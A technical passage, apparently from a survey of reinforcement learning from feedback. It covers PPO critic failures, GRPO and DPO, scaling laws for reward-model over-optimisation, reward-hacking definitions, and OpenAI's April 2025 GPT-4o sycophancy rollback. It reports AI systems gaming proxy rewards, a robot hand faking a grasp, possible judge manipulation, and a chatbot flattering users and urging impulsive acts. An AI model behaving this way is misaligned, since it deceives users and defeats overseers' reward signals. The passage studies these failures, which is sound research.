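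A fully trained critic's predictions can also vary too little over the course of a solution. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, interrupted a policy at many points in its solutions to mathematics problems. From each point, they let it finish several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. This success rate often changed sharply from one step to the next, but the critic's predictions barely moved, and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

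Flat predictions defeat the purpose of having a critic. Li and colleagues gave a reward only at the end and set λ to 1, so each token's advantage was the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that token. If the prediction never changes, every token gets the same advantage, including any that ruined the answer.

They identify two causes. The first follows from the training target. With these settings, the critic learns to predict the same final reward R at every position in a reply. If v_t is its prediction at position t, v̄ is the average prediction and T is the number of positions, its loss splits into two parts:

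(1/T) · Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) · Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the reply, so the loss penalises any change in them. For example, the false summary "The trial starts on Thursday" gets a reward of 0. If the policy was equally likely to write the correct day, an accurate critic predicts 0.5 at two positions before the day and 0 at two positions after it, for a loss of 0.125. A critic that predicts 0.25 at all four positions has a loss of only 0.0625.

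However, no critic could do this on every summary. The opening words are the same whichever day follows, so the critic can't predict 0.25 at those words for false summaries and 0.75 for true ones. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the accurate critic would still have the lowest loss. The variance penalty can therefore explain flattening only when training falls short of those conditions.

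The second cause may explain why it falls short. Neighbouring positions differ by a single token, so the critic represents them almost identically, and training on them changes its parameters in nearly the same direction. Thousands of positions therefore provide far less information than thousands of independent examples would.

The proposed remedy trains the critic at only three well-separated positions in each reply. It reduced the error in the critic's predictions by 36% at 30% of the way through replies, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. Li and colleagues also report better policies at both model sizes they tested. They found flattening in a simple simulated maze too, where it got worse as the maze grew, so the problem isn't specific to language.

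### Noisy rewards and unfinished replies

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) traced collapses to two further problems with the critic. One is that some prompts have much noisier rewards than others. Suppose replies to one prompt always score 0.1, while replies to another score 0 or 1 with equal probability. A perfect critic predicts 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Its error is always zero on the first prompt, but on the second its prediction is always 0.5 too high or too low. These errors cancel over many replies, but in a small batch they don't cancel completely, and the noisy prompt dominates the update.

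More precisely, the average squared size of the critic's update for a prompt is proportional to

(prediction − average reward)² + variance of the reward

As the critic improves, the first term shrinks but the noise remains. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the critic's loss on each prompt by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. They set a minimum divisor so that prompts with identical rewards don't get unlimited weight.

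They also split each of the critic's batches into four smaller ones. Training software caps the size of each update, so one extreme reply can shrink the influence of all the others in its batch. Smaller batches limit this effect to fewer replies, but they also average out less noise. Without the correction for noisy prompts, splitting the batch turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting collapse.

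The other problem is that a reply cut off by the length limit in the middle of its reasoning usually gets a low reward, however good the reasoning was. Developers often leave such replies out of the policy's updates to reduce this noise, and it is natural to leave them out of the critic's training too.

Suppose half of the replies finish, with an average reward of 0.6, and the rest get 0. A critic trained only on finished replies predicts 0.6, so finished replies have an average advantage of 0 and training does not make finishing more likely. A critic trained on all replies predicts 0.3, so finished replies have an average advantage of 0.3 and training makes finishing more likely.

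Zhou and colleagues compared ways of handling unfinished replies on programming problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply. When they left unfinished replies out of both networks' training, the reward among finished replies rose, but the share of replies that reached the limit approached 100%. When they trained both networks on every reply, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Leaving unfinished replies out of only the policy's updates worked best, though the reward still dropped sharply around step 160.

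### Failures that do not need a critic

Unfinished replies add noise to any reinforcement learning on long text. Two other problems are equally general.

The first is a loss of variety. A policy's entropy measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Training on rewards tends to lower entropy because it shifts probability to tokens that have scored well. If entropy falls too far, the policy writes nearly the same reply every time and has no better replies to learn from. Verma describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at about step 30. In later versions of the agent, entropy exploded instead, which makes text increasingly random.

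PPO's clipping can contribute to the loss of variety. Its limits are proportional, so a rare token can gain very little probability in each round. A common adjustment, called Clip-Higher, raises only the upper limit. Zhou and colleagues used 1.28 instead of 1.2 in their mathematics runs. Over ten rounds, the training objective then rewards making a rare but successful token up to about 12 times as probable, compared with 6 times under the usual limit. Verma found that this adjustment alone was not enough.

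The second general problem arises because most projects use one program to write replies quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The replies therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses.

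The difference is small on average but can be very large for individual tokens. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences in probability of up to 1.0, which means that one program gave a token a probability of nearly 1 and the other gave it nearly 0. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a multimodal model, reports that a few such tokens, or even one, often triggered the collapse of a whole reply. A token could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and 0.01 in the training program, while the other tokens in the reply differed by only about 0.001. Milder corrections delayed the explosion in entropy by a few steps, while strict filtering kept the affected data out of training.

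*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch changes as training proceeds, and that repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps it at a safe level. It therefore disputes the view that the mismatch is a fixed numerical flaw. The two accounts are compatible if mismatch and instability can each cause the other. A rounding error can produce a damaging update, and a policy that is already unstable may write more of the unusual text on which the programs' results differ.

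### DPO: training without sampling

Direct preference optimisation avoids most of these failures because it has no critic and, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) points out, learns from a fixed collection of replies. It therefore generates no new replies that could be cut off, and needs no second program whose results could differ from the first's.

*Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) compared DPO and PPO on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. It split the data into 20,000 easy pairs, in which one reply was clearly better, and 60,000 hard ones. DPO reached an average reward of 1.907 when trained on the easy pairs alone and 1.859 when trained on all 80,000. PPO used only the prompts, and it did best with the prompts from all 80,000 pairs.

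A plausible explanation is that DPO trains the model to favour one reply in every pair, even when the two are nearly equal and the human choice was almost random. With PPO, the model can generate a new reply to the same prompt and have that scored instead. However, the difference between DPO's two results is small, and the measure was a reward model's score, which is closer to PPO's objective than to DPO's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how each method uses extra data than about which one produces better replies.

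Huang and colleagues found that DPO also tended to make both replies in a pair less probable, including the preferred one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can improve as long as the rejected reply's probability falls more. The lost probability has to go to replies outside the pair, which no one has judged. DPO is also prone to over-optimisation.

### GRPO: a group average instead of a critic

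Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the sampling but drops the critic. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Suppose a checker gives four answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

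| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.501, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50025 | 0.00043 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

When all the answers in a group get the same reward, those rewards provide no training signal. This is common on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all four answers will be wrong in about 81% of groups. With 16 answers per group, that falls to 44%, but the policy has to generate four times as many answers for each group.

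The last row shows that dividing by the standard deviation also gives a trivial difference in reward the same weight as the difference between right and wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which makes the advantages in the first row 0.75 and −0.25.

GRPO saves the memory and computation that a critic needs, and it avoids the problems of a flat or badly trained one. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of open models largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek's success with GRPO in 2025. But GRPO is still vulnerable to falling entropy and mismatched software. Verma notes that in the paper on DAPO, a widely used refinement of GRPO, a basic GRPO run scored far lower than DAPO and collapsed. GRPO also doesn't try to distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer.

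### The return of the critic in 2026

Interest in critics revived as tasks grew longer. EasyPPO combines Zhou and colleagues' remedies for noisy rewards and unfinished replies. They tested it with 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models on programming (FrontierCS), competition mathematics (AIME24) and questions that require several searches (Search-R1). The table gives each method's best score during training, out of 100. VAPO ran without one of its usual extra objectives, and HL-Gauss PPO uses a critic that sorts rewards into categories.

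| Method | FrontierCS | AIME24 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, with unfinished replies left out of policy updates | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

Each score comes from a single run, and some of the gains are small. AIME24 has 30 problems, so EasyPPO's lead over PPO on it is less than half a problem. The evidence on stability is stronger. EasyPPO was the only method that did not collapse on any task. Zhou and colleagues also ran EasyPPO and its closest rival three times each on FrontierCS, and two of the rival's runs collapsed but none of EasyPPO's did. They did not compare EasyPPO with GRPO.

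Wei and colleagues made that comparison with more ordinary versions of PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same objective for the policy and differed mainly in how they computed advantages. The objective ignored any token whose probability in training was less than half or more than five times its probability in sampling, to guard against mismatches between the training and sampling software.

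PPO generally did better when each update used few replies, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. The explanation is the same trade-off between bias and variance (noise) that lambda controls within PPO. An update is an estimate of the best direction in which to move the parameters, and GRPO's estimate is usually noisier while PPO's is more biased. Wei and colleagues approximate the agreement between the estimated and the true direction as

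agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Agreement is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. B is the number of replies, ν measures the noise, and c is the agreement that would remain with unlimited replies. If PPO has a c of 0.8 and a ν of 100, and GRPO has a c of 1 and a ν of 1,000, then with 16 replies PPO's agreement is 0.30 and GRPO's is 0.13. With 1,500 replies, both are at 0.77. With 10,000, GRPO reaches 0.95 and PPO 0.80, because more replies average out GRPO's noise but don't correct PPO's bias.

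The language-model results follow this pattern. The mathematics runs trained a 3-billion-parameter model, and the terminal runs trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The scores are averages over several tests, for a version of PPO that relies only moderately on its critic:

| Task | Replies per update | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
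| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

In mathematics, a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic scored 46.3 against GRPO's 48.3 at 1,024 replies, as expected from the argument about bias. The critic helps more in longer tasks, because a single reward has to cover more actions. In a simulated running task, GRPO's noise rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 actions to 200, and PPO kept its lead even with the largest batches.

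The mathematics scores are averages over three random seeds, but each terminal score comes from one. Wei and colleagues' margins of error for the terminal agents cover repeated tests of the same trained model, not differences between training runs. PPO's lead of about 5 points could partly be luck, given how much Zhou and colleagues' runs varied from seed to seed.

A more accurate critic did not necessarily produce a better policy. Wei and colleagues showed the critic the correct answer, which was hidden from the policy. By the end of a reply, this critic accounted for 97% of the variation in rewards, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic, yet the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points. This version of PPO relied only lightly on its critic, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that an unstable critic can ruin training.

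Whether a critic saves computation depends on the number of replies per update. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 replies per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours for training the critic beforehand, but PPO used less than half as many GPU-hours even with those included. At 2,048 replies, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. Writing replies took about 80% of GRPO's computing time in these runs, so a critic that extracts more information from each attempt is more useful when attempts are longer and require more computation.

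## Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated judge

In 2020, OpenAI used human labellers to measure over-optimisation in summaries, but each point on a curve measured this way takes many new comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting new human comparisons for each point by using a model in place of the labellers.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, called it the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of replies and marked the reply with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. It trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices and kept the rest for testing. It then optimised a policy against a proxy, by PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the gold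 score at every stage without using it in the optimisation.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 replies, but a description of a tornado highest among 100. The proxy gave the sponge 0.23 and the tornado 0.90, while the gold model gave them 0.48 and −0.34.

### Two laws and their peaks

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, and set that model's average gold reward to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R is close to

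R = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n

R = d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly the curve bends back down.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b · log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b · d.

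These examples use invented coefficients. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and falls back to zero at 25 nats. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at about 20 nats and falls back to zero at about 148 nats.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Rank all the replies the model might write by proxy score, and let u be the share of them that a given reply beats. For a single random reply, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n · u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 replies must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n, this gives the formula already used for the 2020 summaries, log n − (n − 1)/n. It comes to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues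 chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment with 60,000 replies, which confirmed the prediction. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, best-of-n rarely goes far past its peak. Reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion replies per prompt.

The formulas summarise measurements and don't come from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

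### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. With reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while b fell smoothly as they grew. Because of the exponential in the formula, a small drop in b has a large effect on the peak. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

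More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that threshold, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially, so the proxies evidently needed new examples rather than more training steps. Larger proxies didn't need much less data to pass the threshold. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the exact figure may be specific to this setup.

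The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it started out better. However, both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with an almost identical gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not appear to exploit the faulty reward faster. The researchers compared only these two sizes.

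As in the summarisation experiments, reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and also more to over-optimise by the same amount. A policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward, and all of them add to the divergence, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

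### Why the gold reward falls

Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers several mechanisms, and the simplest can't explain the curves.

Suppose that a proxy score is a reply's true quality plus an independent random error, and that both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Choosing replies with high scores then selects for good replies and for lucky errors. Among replies with proxy score s, the average true quality is

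s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. A reply that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average, and one that scores 10 points above average is 5 points better. A higher score still means a better reply, so noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall. The errors therefore either have a different distribution or depend on the reply.

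Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with heavy tails, which means that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, one reply in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such replies once in every thousand attempts raises its average score by at least a point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in every million attempts gets the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. In the limit, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score, almost no divergence, and replies no better than the reference model's. If the chance of an error above t were e^−t, either of the first two policies would have a divergence of about 1 nat.

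So no KL penalty can reliably guard against heavy-tailed errors. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores that were close to normally distributed. They also searched deliberately for high-scoring strings of tokens but found none worth exploiting, since writing the best one 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by only about 0.02 points. They conclude that the decline Gao and colleagues measured probably comes from errors that depend on quality, although a better search might still find heavy tails, and OpenAI's reward models might have had them.

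Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation. If longer replies were usually better in the comparison data, the proxy may learn to score longer replies higher at any length, and training then produces replies so long that extra length no longer makes them better.

The blue-sky example shows how little it takes. Add a reply D, a long and confident answer that is wrong, and give it a probability of 0.001, taken from reply C. Its gold reward is 0, but the proxy gives it 4 because of its length. The proxy scores the other three replies correctly. The table shows the best policy for each strength of the KL penalty:

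| Beta | Probability of reply D | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| 2/3 | 0.10 | 1.63 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| 1/2 | 0.28 | 2.29 | 1.16 | 2.2 |
| 1/3 | 0.78 | 3.54 | 0.40 | 5.3 |

On the reference model's own replies, the correlation between proxy and gold reward is 0.98, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the problem. At first, training mostly makes the good replies more common. Later, reply D increasingly replaces them, and by 5.3 nats the entire improvement is gone.

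### Rewards that nobody can hack

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked what would make a proxy safe however hard anyone optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if changing the policy can raise the expected value of one while lowering that of the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because changing which rooms are cleaned never raises the proxy score while lowering the owner's. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

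This safety disappears once policies can act at random, as language models do. Suppose that the true rewards of replies A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and a proxy gives them 0, 1 and 3. The proxy ranks the replies correctly. A policy that always writes B averages 1 on both rewards. But a policy that writes C 40% of the time and A 60% of the time averages 0.8 on the true reward and 1.2 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same average.

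The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge, because it counts any pair of policies, including pairs that training would never move between. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts instead from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. According to the restatement in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy in the table is hackable in this sense too, because a policy that always wrote reply D would have a gold reward of 0, compared with 0.40 before training. This definition is closer to what developers worry about, but it still concerns a fully optimised policy, and real training stops earlier.

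### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond limiting how far the policy moved from its starting point. Policies trained with different penalties had the same gold reward at the same divergence. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping the run early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold.

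An idealised calculation suggests why. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training step that multiplies each reply's probability by e^(η · advantage), where η is the step size, and then rescales. After enough steps without a penalty, the policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(θ · r), where θ is the sum of the step sizes. The best policy under a penalty has the same form, with θ = 1/β. Both kinds of training therefore pass through the policies in the table, and the penalty only determines which row they end on. The calculation assumes that every reply's probability can change independently, which isn't true of a neural network. In the paper's training runs, the policy's initial response to a changed reward did not depend on β.

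Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's clipping already slows the policy's drift, and they could not say why this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did. The penalty is still useful because it sets a limit in advance, and stopping early is valuable when nobody knows where the peak is.

### The same curve under DPO

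In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with seven values of beta, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones.

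Under all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the good fit isn't evidence for the logarithm in particular. When beta was low, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

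Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to how weakly the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible replies, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the data contain two contradictory judgments, one preferring the first reply to the second and one the reverse. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives those two replies equal probability. That could be 0.5 each, or 0.001 each with 0.998 on the third reply, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible replies, so a policy can fit them well while putting much of its probability on replies nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

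Over-optimisation is also harder to monitor than with a separate reward model. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted which would write the best summaries. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline, so long summaries can't be the whole explanation.

### Ensembles, fresh labels and edited rewards

Reward models trained from different random seeds tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar replies. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) therefore trained five reward models on the same data and combined their scores cautiously. One method takes the lowest of the five scores. Another takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance.

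For example, suppose four models score a reply at 3 and the fifth scores it at −1, while all five score a second reply at 2. The first reply ranks higher by plain average, 2.2 to 2. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 2 to −1, and by the variance method, 2 to 0.92 if the variance is multiplied by 0.5.

The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and in some experiments 25% of its labels were flipped at random to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n, neither cautious method over-optimised, even with 12,500 replies per prompt, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a penalty of 0.2, which also removed much of the improvement.

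Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one of the five models doesn't overrate the reply. But all five are trained on the same comparisons and start from the same pretrained model. If the data suggest that longer is better, all five may overrate long replies, and the lowest score will then be too high as well.

New labels can correct a shared mistake, because they cover the replies that the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law predicts for this. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, with a new reward model each time, the total gold reward is

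k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The gain from k rounds over a single round is b · d · log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 · b · d, but going from three to four adds only 0.29 · b · d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a simulated judge that labelled replies to 1,000 instructions in each round. The gap between proxy and gold narrowed with every round, and most methods gained little after the third. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. The diminishing returns fit the formula, but they are weak support for it. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last, whereas the most reliable procedure restarted the policy from the SFT model in each round.

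Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked clearly better than using only the latest ones. Over-optimised policies were also hard to repair. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, its average gold reward was still no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because the policy had lost so much variety.

Fresh labels cost money, so some researchers try to keep the reward model up to date without them. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's internal representations into the reward model and retrain the reward model's last layers at every step, using the replies it already scores highest and lowest. They report that win rates on a chat benchmark rose by 5 to 8 points. Without new judgments, however, this method has no obvious way to correct the reward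 model's confident mistakes.

Developers also edit reward models directly, for instance to penalise long replies. Testing each edit takes a training run, so Wang and colleagues looked for a way to predict the results. They sampled replies from the current policy and measured how the gap between proxy and gold reward varied with how much an edit would change each reply's score. The ranking of edits this produced had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking of their actual effects on the gap over the first 30 training steps. By step 200, the ranking of their artificial edits had reversed, though real upgrades to the reward model kept their order. A short trial run can therefore favour an edit that makes things worse in a longer one.

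### How far a dataset can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from the reference model, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

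The limit on the gain comes from a simple model in which every possible reply has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. The best of N replies is, on average, about σ · √(2 · log N) better than a typical one. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies. If a fraction p of them are relevant to a given prompt, the data can be used to identify at most the best of about 2pM replies, which limits the gain to about σ · √(2 · log(2pM)).

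The KL budget sets a separate limit, and the lower of the two limits applies. For any positive number t, a policy that moves K nats can gain at most K/t + t · σ²/2. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ · √(2K).

This suggests stopping when K is close to log(pM). Stopping earlier leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while going further can't add much true reward and gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. With 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6 nats, but if only one reply in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, log(pM) is 5.7. Collecting ten times as much data raises the stopping point by only 2.3 nats.

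The formula describes true reward levelling off rather than falling. In the theoretical model, the ideal proxy gives each reply its expected true reward given the data, so a reply with no data gets an average score. Optimising this proxy never lowers the expected true reward. This suggests that scarce data alone doesn't cause the fall, and that the fall starts when a reward model gives high scores to replies it has no evidence about.

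Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 replies. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80% for √M. Log M did about as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin.

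These experiments support the slow growth with data better than they support the stopping rule. Nobody has measured p, and its value could shift the recommended budget by several nats. The researchers also reweighted or selected samples from the reference model instead of training policies. PPO uses much more KL divergence than these methods for the same improvement, so a budget of 6 nats that suits best-of-n could be far too strict for PPO.

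### What a simulated judge leaves out

Gao and colleagues measured how far a proxy's scores differ from the gold model's, but not how far the gold model's scores differ from what people want, which is a second source of over-optimisation. The riddle is an example of the second. Out of 30,000 replies, the one the proxy scored highest described a pothole as a weakness in a surface that lets water in. The gold model gave this reply 0.55, more than it gave "A sponge", so it counts as an improvement in the experiment, although most people would not consider it one.

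The simulation may also make over-optimisation look milder than it is. The gold model and the proxies all began as GPT-3 models, so they may make the same mistakes. If both overrate confident or lengthy replies, the gold score keeps rising as the policy exploits that weakness, and the measured peak comes after the point where people would start to object.

Adding random label noise doesn't fully imitate people either, because random errors average out as the data grow, but people often make the same errors repeatedly. The labellers who rewarded copied sentences in 2019 would have kept doing so however many more summaries they compared. People may also choose a reply because it looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

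They cautioned that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the laws might not hold for models that are. The rise and fall isn't an artefact of the simulation, since OpenAI had already found a curve of the same shape with human labellers in 2020. The coefficients may not carry over to human judges, though, and Aouad and colleagues still list human preferences among the things left to test. People can also come to like a policy that flatters them, which a simulation with a fixed reward model can't reproduce. ChatGPT's users encountered this difference in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o.

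## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on user approval

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised everything they wrote. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts the episode as part of a New York Times investigation, for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

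Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI spent two days monitoring the release. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, because this can alter behaviour without training. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

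### Adding up several rewards

InstructGPT learned from a single reward model. By 2025 OpenAI was combining many reward signals, which covered whether a reply was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y) + …

OpenAI gives neither its formula nor its weights, but it does say that the relative weights shape the behaviour that training produces.

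The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

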